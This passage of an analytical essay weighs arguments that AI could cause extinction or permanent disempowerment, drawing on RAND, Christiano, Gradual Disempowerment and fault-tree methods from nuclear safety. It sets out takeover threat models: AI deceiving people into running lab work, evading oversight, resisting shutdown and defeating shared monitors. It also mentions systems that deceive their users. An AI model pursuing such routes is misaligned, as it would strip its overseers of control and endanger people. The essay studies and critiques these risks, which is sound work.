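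A list like this also addresses the objection that arguments about extinction don't show where anyone could intervene. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on chemicals that heat the planet, and better surveillance for pandemics, all of which would help whether the attacker was a machine, a government or a cult. He also supports research on AI safety. He opposes shutting AI development down because he thinks people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. This is a judgement about values, and someone could accept all of his findings and still think the benefits don't justify a small chance of extinction.

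### Lego without instructions

The requirements for physical control and human help raise the practical question of how hard an attack would be to carry out. That question came up again in September 2026, when Carnegie Mellon professor Eric Xing compared making a lethal virus to building with Lego without the instructions. He said the pieces have to be put together in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right surroundings, and one misplaced piece can ruin the whole thing. He added that drug design would be very easy if designs usually worked.

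Thomas Larsen and Soares gave their answers in the same news story, though not directly to Xing. Larsen thought an AI could trick somebody into doing the laboratory work, and in support he pointed out that many people already ask AI systems exactly which experiments to run. Soares said the AI might not need to trick anyone, because it could use an automated biological laboratory.

Soares's answer, like Larsen's, leaves open whether the work would succeed. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes than a human chemist, but if some of the difficulty comes from facts that nobody has measured yet, it has to run experiments, which take time, materials and space, and leave traces. A plan that works only on the fiftieth attempt needs far more deceived helpers and supplies than one that works on the first, which makes RAND's requirement of concealment much harder to meet.

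Some evidence counts against Xing's pessimism. Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* reports that Stanford researchers used an AI model trained on genetic sequences to help create 16 new viruses, so some designs do work without decades of effort. But making a virus that functions is far easier than making one that could kill nearly everybody.

Information Age objects more broadly that such stories confuse intelligence with power. A machine that wanted to cover the Earth in paper clip factories would need planning permission. Campaigners would take it to court, and protesters would block the bulldozers, as people increasingly do over data centres. This objection works well against scenarios in which an AI announces its plans while ordinary law still works, but it is weaker if the AI's projects make people rich. Companies go on building data centres, for example, despite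 the opposition.

Hacking also faces physical obstacles. Heidy Khlaaf noted that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, got in on a USB drive. Someone had to carry the drive, so this attack also depended on human help. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar who advises the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on security, said that very few people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons. He suspects that the experience of creating a program makes programmers overestimate what it could do in the world. That may explain why some of them believe AI could cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

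Soares takes the physical bottleneck more seriously than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He worries that once robots can build power stations, factories and more robots, people may find that they have silently passed the point of no return. RAND reached nearly the same condition by working backward. Scripps News responds that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling a humanoid robot. Those delays are a reason to doubt a forecast of extinction within ten years, but not to think that nobody will ever build such machines. Kaveh's complaint that moving material takes a long time is also mostly an objection to the timing.

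### Explaining loss of control instead

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that aims to inform the public about such dangers, replied to the RAND study a month after it came out. It argued that the team should have worked backward from loss of control instead of extinction, and that calculating how many people would survive was irrelevant. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI could take control in a similar way, perhaps helped by propaganda and hired workers. It would then have unlimited time to cause extinction by any means it liked, if it wanted to.

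The Observatory also asked why an advanced AI would keep to the three routes that RAND had picked. Stuart Russell makes a similar point in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report. He said chimpanzees probably couldn't list all the ways humans could wipe them out, and mentioned that a future system might remove oxygen from the atmosphere. Russell is right that no list of routes can be complete, and RAND's three findings cannot prove safety. The list is still useful because it shows what each route would require, and if very different routes all require the same thing, an unlisted route may well require it too.

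The Observatory's reply changes the question RAND asked. This is an improvement for anyone worried about existential catastrophe in general, because extinction is only one form of it. One reader objected that RAND had deliberately limited its scope to extinction and was not trying to reassure anyone about other catastrophes. That is true, but Vermeer's article also argued against halting AI, and a policy conclusion that broad requires analyzing the other outcomes too.

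The reply also bears on RAND's original question, because three of RAND's four requirements become much easier to meet if people have already lost the power to resist. The AI would no longer have to conceal anything, and isolated communities couldn't hold out for ever against an AI that could search for centuries. It also wouldn't need to manage without people at first, since it could keep them working at its power stations until robots were ready to take over.

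Unlimited time gives an AI the opportunity to kill everyone, but not a reason to do it. An AI securely in control has less to fear from people than one still fighting them, so it may have less reason to kill them. This fits Eli Lifland's view that a misaligned AI would probably not kill everyone after taking over. An author therefore still needs an argument about motive to conclude that everyone dies, but not to conclude that humanity permanently loses control.

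The Dutch example is weaker evidence than the Observatory suggests. German troops had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days, so the bombing was only the last part of a successful invasion. The Blitz later killed more than 40,000 people in Britain, a larger share of the population than the bombing killed in the Netherlands, but Britain did not surrender. The occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years because outside armies defeated Germany. For the Observatory's argument to work, an AI would have to control the whole world, so that no outside army was left, and keep that control even if people had centuries to try to regain their freedom.

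So the missing steps now come earlier in the scenario. A proponent has to explain how billions of people become unable to take back control, rather than how the last survivors die. Backchaining works here too. Just before permanent loss of control, every attempt to correct or stop the system fails. Before that, the system has access to things that matter, and people either don't notice what it is doing or can't agree to act.

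Working a little further back from extinction leads to conditions that researchers can test. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, Axios explains, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. None of these abilities is exotic, and researchers can measure each one before it becomes dangerous. By September, Axios was already pointing to AI agents that behaved like the rogue systems people fear.

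### When damage becomes permanent

An academic paper from October 2026 concentrates on the step that RAND's survivors bring into view, from worldwide damage to an outcome that nobody can undo. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints:

- *human extinction*, in which no living member of the species remains
- *irreversible civilisational collapse*, in which people may survive but permanently lose what they would need to rebuild a viable civilisation
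- *permanent disempowerment*, in which people permanently lose meaningful influence over the future, even if they are numerous and well off

RAND studied only the first of these, and the Observatory wanted it to study the last. The middle one matters because showing that people would survive does not show that they would recover. One endpoint also does not have to lead to another.

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how trouble could start from how it could spread. It could start with a misaligned system acting by itself, people misusing a system that works perfectly, a careless organisation, or competitors deploying unsafe systems because they fear falling behind. It could spread through infrastructure, computer networks, military escalation, biological or chemical misuse, the economy, public information or the concentration of power, and several of these could fail together. For example,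 if communications fail, repair crews cannot coordinate, so the outage lasts longer and other services that depend on communications begin to fail.

For outcomes that begin with a disaster, they give an illustrative sequence in which a dangerous process has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop it fail, the damage reaches the scale of civilisation, and then preservation or recovery fails. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. For instance, research on power grids may show that failures cascade without showing that people could never rebuild. Some outcomes may skip steps, and disempowerment might happen gradually, without any disaster.

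A short formula keeps these possibilities apart:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here E is any of the three endpoints, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if that catastrophe happens. The last term covers endpoints reached without such a catastrophe. The formula is true by the rules of probability and can't tell us how large the numbers are, but it shows which number an argument has left out. Arguing only that AI could cause a terrible catastrophe gives a reason to raise P(C) but no reason to think Q is low. RAND's arithmetic is a reason to think Q is high as far as extinction is concerned, but it has much less bearing on the other two endpoints, which also count towards Q.

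The formula also shows that a safeguard can reduce the risk while lowering Q, the chance that people would avoid all three endpoints after a catastrophe. Anyone who looked only at Q would wrongly conclude that such a safeguard had made the world more dangerous. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and Q is 90%, so the risk from this branch is 1%. A new safeguard then prevents most of the milder catastrophes and a few of the worst, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4%. Q falls to 80% because the remaining catastrophes are worse on average, but the risk still falls to 0.8%.

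Sienicki and Sienicki are just as strict about the word "permanent". A society that has not recovered after fifty years might still recover later. Anyone who calls a loss irreversible has to explain what would block every realistic path to recovery, such as an AI that keeps suppressing attempts to rebuild or an environment that no longer supports farming.

The paper does not supply that explanation for any particular case, so it does not give Marcus the account he asked for of how everyone would die. It also estimates no probabilities, and its symbols for capability, autonomy and weak safeguards have no units, so nobody could use them to calculate a risk. It is more useful as a checklist for someone writing such an account, because it shows where the account has to say more than "and then society collapses".

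It also proposes replacing the question "what is the probability that AI causes extinction?" with smaller ones, such as how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how often they can stop it after detecting it. Experiments and incidents can give partial answers to both. The chance of recovery is much harder to learn about this way, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, because a local disaster is a poor model of a global one. When a city floods, unaffected places can send food, engineers and money, but a global disaster might leave no such places.

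## Assessing arguments for slow catastrophe

Some arguments for existential catastrophe contain no attack. AI systems take over more and more of the work of running a society, various things get worse, and eventually people cannot put them right. Gary Marcus's question about how every human dies doesn't fit such an argument well. Neither do RAND's requirements, which begin with an actor that aims at extinction. But a critic still needs something to check, because any list of worrying trends could end with the words "and then society collapses". The author of such an argument has to show four things:

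1. *The harms interact.* Together they do more damage than they would separately.
2. *The interaction grows.* Each round of damage causes more damage instead of dying away.
3. *Correction fails.* People notice too late, cannot agree what to do, or try and lose.
4. *The result is irreversible.* Nobody can undo it later, even with centuries to try.

It is easy to confuse the first two. Suppose each unit of harm causes r further units by weakening something else, those cause r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is:

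total harm = original harm × 1 / (1 − r)

Suppose each unit of harm causes r further units. If r is 0.5, the total harm levels off at twice the original, and if r is 0.9, at ten times. If r reaches 1, the harm keeps growing until something else limits it. Harms can therefore interact strongly without growing indefinitely. Correction is anything that lowers r, which nobody has measured for a whole society.

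### A blackout on three continents

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that existential risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

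Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another, to follow a disruption through the economy, politics and the military in four stages. Something small goes wrong, the effects spread along existing connections, they amplify one another, and at some threshold the whole system changes abruptly. In a decisive catastrophe, one superintelligence disturbs every part of society, whereas in an accumulative one, many AI systems each disturb a few parts, and each disturbance leaves society less able to correct itself.

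Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

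The scenario is convincing about how risks interact, because the years of disinformation explain why people cannot cooperate when the power fails. The trigger is less convincing. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but blackouts across three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. The larger the trigger, the less of the catastrophe can be attributed to accumulation. One way to test how much accumulation matters is to ask how much better today's society would cope with the same attack.

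She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread quickly, but not that it lasts, since most economies recovered within a few years. Interconnection can also help recovery, because countries can send each other vaccines, food and engineers.

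### Losing the capacity to cope

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Adam Bales's *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) divides the argument that AI will cause one into three claims. The first is that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. The second is that these harms will interact, making the total much greater than the sum of what each would do alone. The third is that the total will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

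Bales looks for harms that weaken society's ability to deal with *any* problem, instead of pairing harms one by one. He describes four ways this could happen. Inequality can produce frustrated people who want to overthrow the elite, and the unrest weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can use up money, staff and patience, as COVID did in British hospitals. Rich people can buy protection from the damage and lose interest in repairing it. Disinformation can stop people from agreeing on what is wrong. This is much better than a list of trends. It gives a reason to expect both that the harms interact and that society fails to correct them, and researchers can look for the same process in past crises.

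Bales claims that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to explore, not that it is likely. He compares his work to NASA's when it asks how a space mission could go wrong. He assumes without argument that power stays spread among many people and institutions for the coming decades, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has insatiable goals. He also sets aside most of what might help, such as AI strengthening cyber defence more than attack, or dramatic accidents leading to careful regulation. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but an argument that slow catastrophe is *probable* would also need to weigh these factors.

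He sees three routes from a polycrisis to existential catastrophe. A few people or countries might gain extreme power, competing AI systems might end up running a world that nobody steers, or an AI might take over a society too weak to resist. He says either of the first two could destroy humanity's potential if it persisted, and gives some reasons it might, such as that any group giving up AI would fall behind its rivals. These are reasons to expect a long period of misery or stagnation, but they don't show that it would never end. It is clearer how a takeover would end in catastrophe, but the polycrisis only makes a takeover easier, so this route still depends on the usual arguments about the AI's motive and means.

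### A whimper or a bang

Bales draws on an older account, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019), in which Christiano argued that failure would probably not come from one malicious system taking its makers by surprise. He described failure in two parts. In the first, machine learning keeps getting better at delivering whatever people can measure. For instance, companies pursue profit until doing so mostly means manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People gradually lose any real influence over where society is going, and humanity goes out "with a whimper". In the second part, the "bang", training also produces systems that seek influence and behave well only while it benefits them. Some of them fail after a local shock, their failures set off others, and people cannot recover.

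A later critic put the chance of this leading to an existential catastrophe below 0.1%. On the critic's reading, each AI is too weak to take over alone and runs perhaps 1% of the world or less. The systems have different goals and enter service years apart, so they would fail separately, leaving time for lawsuits and new laws. If a company's AI used up too much oxygen, a journalist's AI would expose it. The critic also argues that isolated peoples in the Amazon would survive any breakdown of technology, and that recovery came within about a thousand years even after the fall of Rome.

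Defenders replied that a public outcry matters only while people still control the media and the government. Once people lost that control, the AIs would settle questions about oxygen among themselves. One reader noted that humans have nearly wiped out chimpanzees without planning to, and put the chance of extinction in Christiano's scenario at about 90%. The critic then conceded that the AIs in the story were probably more capable, and in more powerful positions, than first assumed. The critic still thought the risk was small but no longer felt able to put an upper limit on it.

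Much of the gap between 0.1% and 90% came from different readings of Christiano's post, which was vague enough to allow both. The critic imagined that people were still in charge when things began to go wrong, while the defenders imagined that people had already lost control. Another reader complained that the post gave no way to distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones, and asked whether the AIs would need to control the armed forces.

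Richard Ngo questioned the second part. He argued that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another. Nobody could stop every world leader from launching a coup at once, but that does not make it likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered with China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. This is a good answer to Ngo, but China was later reunified, so the example does not show that such a loss of control would be irreversible.

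Christiano did offer an argument on that point on AXRP (2021). He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that opposed going back and could stop anyone who tried. This could make the change permanent, but only if the AIs do oppose reversing it. Christiano has since said that misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem gets locked in. The last step of his slow story therefore depends on the argument for AI takeover and is open to the same objections.

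### When nobody needs people's work

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to reach the same conclusion without assuming any power-seeking AI. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without them. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to workers. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxes, so they can more easily ignore their citizens. If AI did most of the work, any government might come to resemble an oil state, and its police and soldiers might be AIs that never refuse an order.

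People could try to use one system to repair another, but Kulveit and colleagues think this may backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income. Nobody is poor, but citizens now rely on a state that no longer needs them. Countries that limit AI to avoid this may fall behind countries that do not. These are reasons to expect the harm to spread and be difficult to correct, and most arguments of this kind lack such reasons.

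In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the people in their scenarios hardly resist. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Jedlička thinks that the mere expectation of superhuman AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. He calls this a social singularity. He also expects events to differ between the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ.

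Jedlička is right that neither work examines resistance in much detail, but he overstates how far they ignore it. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens do resist surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could help a state predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička himself accepts that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect. His point about countries is harder to answer. If people kept control in even one large country, they might later help the others. Kulveit and colleagues would expect that country to be economically weaker, but the others' loss of control would be permanent only if it always stayed too weak to help them.

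People also disagree about whether well-behaved AI would solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each system follow its designer's intentions is not enough. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* replied that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, would be. It would help, since people could still stop or change any system they came to regret. But someone has to give the order, and a company that profits from the system may not want to. Another reader pointed out that any loss of control has to be measured against a baseline. Even now, a majority of citizens cannot reliably get a particular data centre switched off.

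### No single cause

In 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety lab Apollo Research, described a scenario he calls catastrophe through chaos. The scenario fits Boaz Barak's guess that, if things go badly, no single cause will stand out. AI systems behave well enough to be extremely useful, but they regularly deceive their users and sometimes cause deaths. No single failure is bad enough to justify stopping. At least three companies are within six months of one another, and the United States and China are racing. Then, over six months to three years, AI advances from systems that transform the economy to superintelligence, and every problem gets worse at once. Everyone involved sees the danger and blames somebody else for the decision to continue.

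Hobbhahn's scenario is slow only in comparison with an overnight takeover. It explains very well why correction might fail. Each decision to carry on looks reasonable when the present system's benefits exceed its harms and the danger comes from its successors. Hobbhahn says much less about the catastrophe itself. He compares the situation to a powder keg and admits he has no exact story of how it goes off. He finds this unsatisfying because he would prefer to work backward from one decisive event and concentrate on preventing it.

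Hobbhahn likens the mood to the Cold War combined with the start of the First World War. Both are good examples of leaders stumbling into danger under pressure, but the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange, and humanity recovered from the First World War, though it killed millions. To argue for an *existential* catastrophe, he would have to explain why people could not recover this time.

### One chain, link by link

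The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is the easiest of these to check, because Kulveit and colleagues set out most of it as numbered claims. In the table, "argued" means they give reasons for a link, though not necessarily sufficient ones. "Assumed" means they mostly take the link for granted, and "missing" means the conclusion needs support they do not supply.

| Link | Status | Support, or what is lacking |
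|---|---|---|
| Economies and states serve people partly because they need them | Argued | Labour's share of GDP; the example of oil states |
| AI becomes able to do nearly all of people's work | Assumed | Says little about which jobs might remain |
| Competition pushes firms and states to use it | Argued | Those who hold back lose to those who do not |
| Institutions drift away from what people want | Argued | They no longer need workers, taxpayers or soldiers |
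| Drift in one system spreads to others | Argued | Corporate lobbying; citizens dependent on state payments |
| People fail to correct it | Partly argued | Surveillance and competition, but little on organised resistance |
| The loss is global and permanent | Missing | Stated, with only a partial reason |

Shorter versions of the argument leave out more steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual loss of control as a flowchart in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to survive. Between the last two steps, governments would have to fail to redistribute the money. The flowchart also needs a further step at the end, because people might recover from even terrible poverty.

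Whether people lose control permanently matters most in the milder version of the scenario. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future of relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. This would not be an existential catastrophe if people could take back control after a century.

The partial reason in the last row is a good one. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. A regime with an economy run by machines might not face that limit. This answers the objection about past civilisations better than Kasirzadeh's reply about COVID, because it identifies something that helped people recover before and might be absent next time. But it rules out only one way of recovering. Machine-run states could still break down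 or fight one another, and some AI systems might side with people.

Unsurprisingly, these arguments tend to be weakest in explaining how a disaster would end humanity. History has plenty of examples of harms that spread and governments that fail to act, but none of a disaster that humanity didn't survive. A slow catastrophe also gives people more chances to change course than a sudden one, so the author has to explain how those chances run out.

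Sienicki and Sienicki's rule about the word "permanent" applies here too, so an argument for slow catastrophe must explain what blocks each way of regaining influence. Strikes stop working when employers no longer need workers, people can't accept switching the systems off when hospitals and food supplies depend on them, and outside help is impossible once no independent country is left. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Those figures would measure how much influence people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. A government could test that more directly by trying to run an essential service without its AI systems for a week.

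## Building a fault tree

The table of links for *Gradual Disempowerment* treats the argument as a single chain in which every link has to hold. In many other arguments about AI, a dangerous system could come about in several ways and would have to get past several safeguards. A fault tree can show both. It is a diagram that breaks one unwanted event into the combinations of causes that could produce it.

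According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used the method in 1962 to check the safety of the Minuteman missile's launch controls, and Boeing then improved it. NASA was slower to adopt it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes an early calculation that gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success. The result discouraged the agency from doing such calculations until after it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

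### Gates, basic events and cut sets

The analyst writes the unwanted event, which engineers call the top event, at the top of the page and asks what could directly cause it. The causes go under an OR gate if any one of them would be enough, and under an AND gate if the event needs all of them. The analyst then asks the same question about each cause, stopping at basic events, which are simple enough to estimate or prevent directly. This is backchaining with the alternative causes included in the diagram. For example, RAND's four requirements for extinction would go under an AND gate, and its three routes under an OR gate.

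Here is a small tree for an AI catastrophe. Both its structure and its numbers are invented.

- Catastrophe (AND)
  - The AI has a harmful aim (OR)
    - by accident, through faulty training: 0.10
    - by misuse, because somebody gives it one: 0.05
  - It is capable enough to cause a catastrophe: 0.5
  - The company's monitoring fails to stop it: 0.3
  - Outside defenders fail to stop it: 0.2

Each gate has its own probability rule:

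AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If A and B are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely, then "P(B, given A)" is simply P(B). The subtraction in the OR rule avoids counting the cases where both happen twice. If everything in the example is independent:

harmful aim = 0.10 + 0.05 − (0.10 × 0.05) = 0.145

catastrophe = 0.145 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.00435, or about 0.4%

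A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were missing. The example has two. One consists of faulty training, sufficient capability and the failure of both safeguards, and the other has misuse in place of faulty training. A critic who complains about missing steps is in effect asking for a cut set, a full list of what has to go wrong. Cut sets also show where to intervene. Preventing misuse would still leave the path through faulty training, but either safeguard would block both paths if it always worked.

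An event tree covers the same ground in the other direction. It starts from one initiating event and branches at each safeguard that may work or fail. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, gives the example of a burst pipe that drains cooling water from a reactor. In the AI example, the initiating event is that a capable system with a harmful aim begins to act, which has a probability of 0.145 × 0.5, or 7.25%. The three possible endings are:

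- the company's monitoring stops it: 5.1%
- the monitoring fails, but outside defenders stop it: 1.7%
- both fail: 0.4%

The event tree gives the same probability of catastrophe as the fault tree but also shows near misses. In this example, about four last-minute rescues would occur for every catastrophe, so people would probably get some warning.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The best-known use of these methods addressed a problem much like that of estimating AI risk. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how likely a major reactor accident was, but no large commercial reactor had ever had one. In March 1972 one of its advisers met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed using fault trees and the growing body of operating data to add up the probabilities of countless chains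 of failures. Pumps and valves failed often enough to provide statistics, which did not exist for meltdowns.

The work took three years and cost $3 million. Some officials hoped it would prove reactors safe by comparing them with other dangers, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor safety in 1975. The finished study, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, came out in October 1975. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way.

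Critics attacked the calculations so fiercely that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the method was sound. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. The study's team had too little data, used some poor statistics and did not deal properly with failures that share a cause. It had also examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about a hundred, without allowing for the extra uncertainty. The study's executive summary, the only part most people read, hid much of this.

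Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average figure was most likely 12 times too high, which would make the study too pessimistic. But it also supported the reviewers by finding that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

Engineers kept the method and became more careful with the totals. Lewis and colleagues had praised the study for showing which kinds of accident mattered most, and complained that the NRC was not acting on this. Human error and small coolant leaks both ranked high. Six months later, in March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The accident suggested that the study had ranked the dangers sensibly, though one accident can't confirm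 a probability of one in 20,000.

The NRC published a handbook on the method in 1981 and now combines such calculations with engineering judgement throughout its regulation. Lochbaum describes a typical use, in which the components that contribute most to the risk get more inspection and testing. This requires only a rough ranking of those components. Lewis and colleagues gave advice that would also suit most arguments about AI. They recommended drawing the trees even where data are lacking, to find the possible sequences of events, and stating the limits of knowledge without pressure to quantify everything.

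### Safeguards that fail together

The most serious technical flaw in WASH-1400 was its treatment of common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for one shared reason. An AND gate multiplies the safeguards' small failure probabilities, which makes an accident look very unlikely, but the result is too low if the failures share a cause.

The study's calculation for control rods shows how wrong a fault tree's estimate can be. Operators insert these rods to stop a reactor's chain reaction, and the team estimated the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. But if all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does, the figure is one in a million. The team could not decide between these figures and took their geometric mean, one in a billion. Lewis and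 colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this choice "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times higher.

Experience was a better guide than either model. At the Kahl reactor in Germany, all the new relays in the shutdown circuit had the same defect because their plastic coating had not cured properly. Adding another relay from the same batch would not have helped. Then, in March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The builders had broken the rules for keeping the cables apart. At the worst point the operators lost control of all eleven relief valves, but they improvised, repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

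In the invented AI example, suppose that the company and the outside defenders use the same AI model to recognise attacks. An attack that fools the company will then usually fool the defenders too. If the defenders fail 80% of the time when the company's monitoring has failed, the calculation becomes:

0.145 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0174, or about 1.7%

The risk is four times as high, although neither safeguard looks any worse when tested on attacks that the other can handle. The defenders' original 20% failure rate now applies only to attacks that the company's monitoring would catch, and over all attacks they fail 38% of the time. There is also less warning, because the defenders now stop only one attack for every four that get past them, whereas with independent safeguards they stopped four for every one. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that people can learn a great deal from partial failures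 when accidents need several independent ones, but common causes take away much of that chance.

Anyone who draws a fault tree for AI should therefore ask, at every AND gate, what single cause could make all the inputs happen at once. For example, if one AI monitors another that was trained in a similar way, both may have the same hidden aims. Competitive pressure can lead a company to weaken its testing, monitoring and security at the same time. A capable misaligned AI could itself be the common cause, because it would have a reason to defeat every safeguard in its way.

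### Branches nobody drew

Suppose that the analyst in the AI example has overlooked a further path to catastrophe, with a probability of 2%, that is independent of the others and bypasses both safeguards. It belongs under an OR gate at the top of the tree. Adding it to the original 0.435% gives:

0.00435 + 0.02 − (0.00435 × 0.02) = 0.0243, or about 2.4%

More than four-fifths of the risk now comes from a path that was not in the original tree. Halving the failure rate of the company's monitoring would therefore reduce the risk only from 2.4% to 2.2%, although the original tree would show it falling by half.

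Leaving out an alternative makes the calculated risk too low, or at best leaves it unchanged, while leaving out a necessary condition has the opposite effect. If catastrophe also required robots that could replace human workers, for example, the tree would need another input under its AND gate, and the probability would fall. Critics of AI risk therefore have good reason to look for missing conditions, and proponents to look for missing alternatives, but a fair analyst has to look for both.

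Lewis and colleagues accepted that no tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, but they asked analysts to show with reasonable assurance that whatever they had left out was small. The group could not agree on whether WASH-1400 had done so. Some members had a "nagging uncertainty" that something important would turn up, while others thought that several hundred reactor-years of experience would probably have revealed it by then. Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could add up all the known and unknown accident sequences in such a complex system with much confidence. Analysts of superintelligence have no comparable operating experience to draw on.

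People are also bad at noticing what a tree leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment with a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches, such as a flat battery and a faulty ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated each branch's share of starting failures, and on average gave the last one about 8%.

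Other participants saw a tree without three of the named branches: the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. With a different three branches removed, the share should have been 61% but was 23%. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches. People also judged a cause to be more important when the researchers split its branch into two.

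The participants may have been more reasonable than they seem. Some may have assumed that a professional-looking diagram included the main causes, and some may have filed a missing cause under a similar remaining branch. Neither explanation is reassuring about trees for AI catastrophe, because the people who draw them can't learn the main causes from decades of breakdowns. One precaution is to have several people draw the tree separately before seeing each other's versions. Including a branch labelled "other" acknowledges that the tree may be incomplete, but the experiment suggests that readers will give that branch too little weight.

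### A tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for the kind of story Nick Bostrom made famous, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself until it can take over the world. The top event is a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction, caused by a superintelligence. Two main branches meet at an AND gate, and each has three conditions.

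For the AI to gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

- superintelligence has to be possible through self-improvement
- people have to build a "seed AI" that can start the process
- containment has to fail

For it to use that advantage to cause a catastrophe:

- people have to fail to make its goals safe
- it has to fail to make its own goals safe
- nothing must deter it

All six conditions are necessary, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. This is difficult because the tree has many OR gates further down, where any one of several causes is enough. People might build a seed AI from a new design, by copying a human brain into software, or in some other way, so banning one method would leave the others. The AI's goals could be unsafe because nobody tries to make them safe, the theory is wrong, somebody makes a coding mistake, an adversary interferes, or for some other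 reason.

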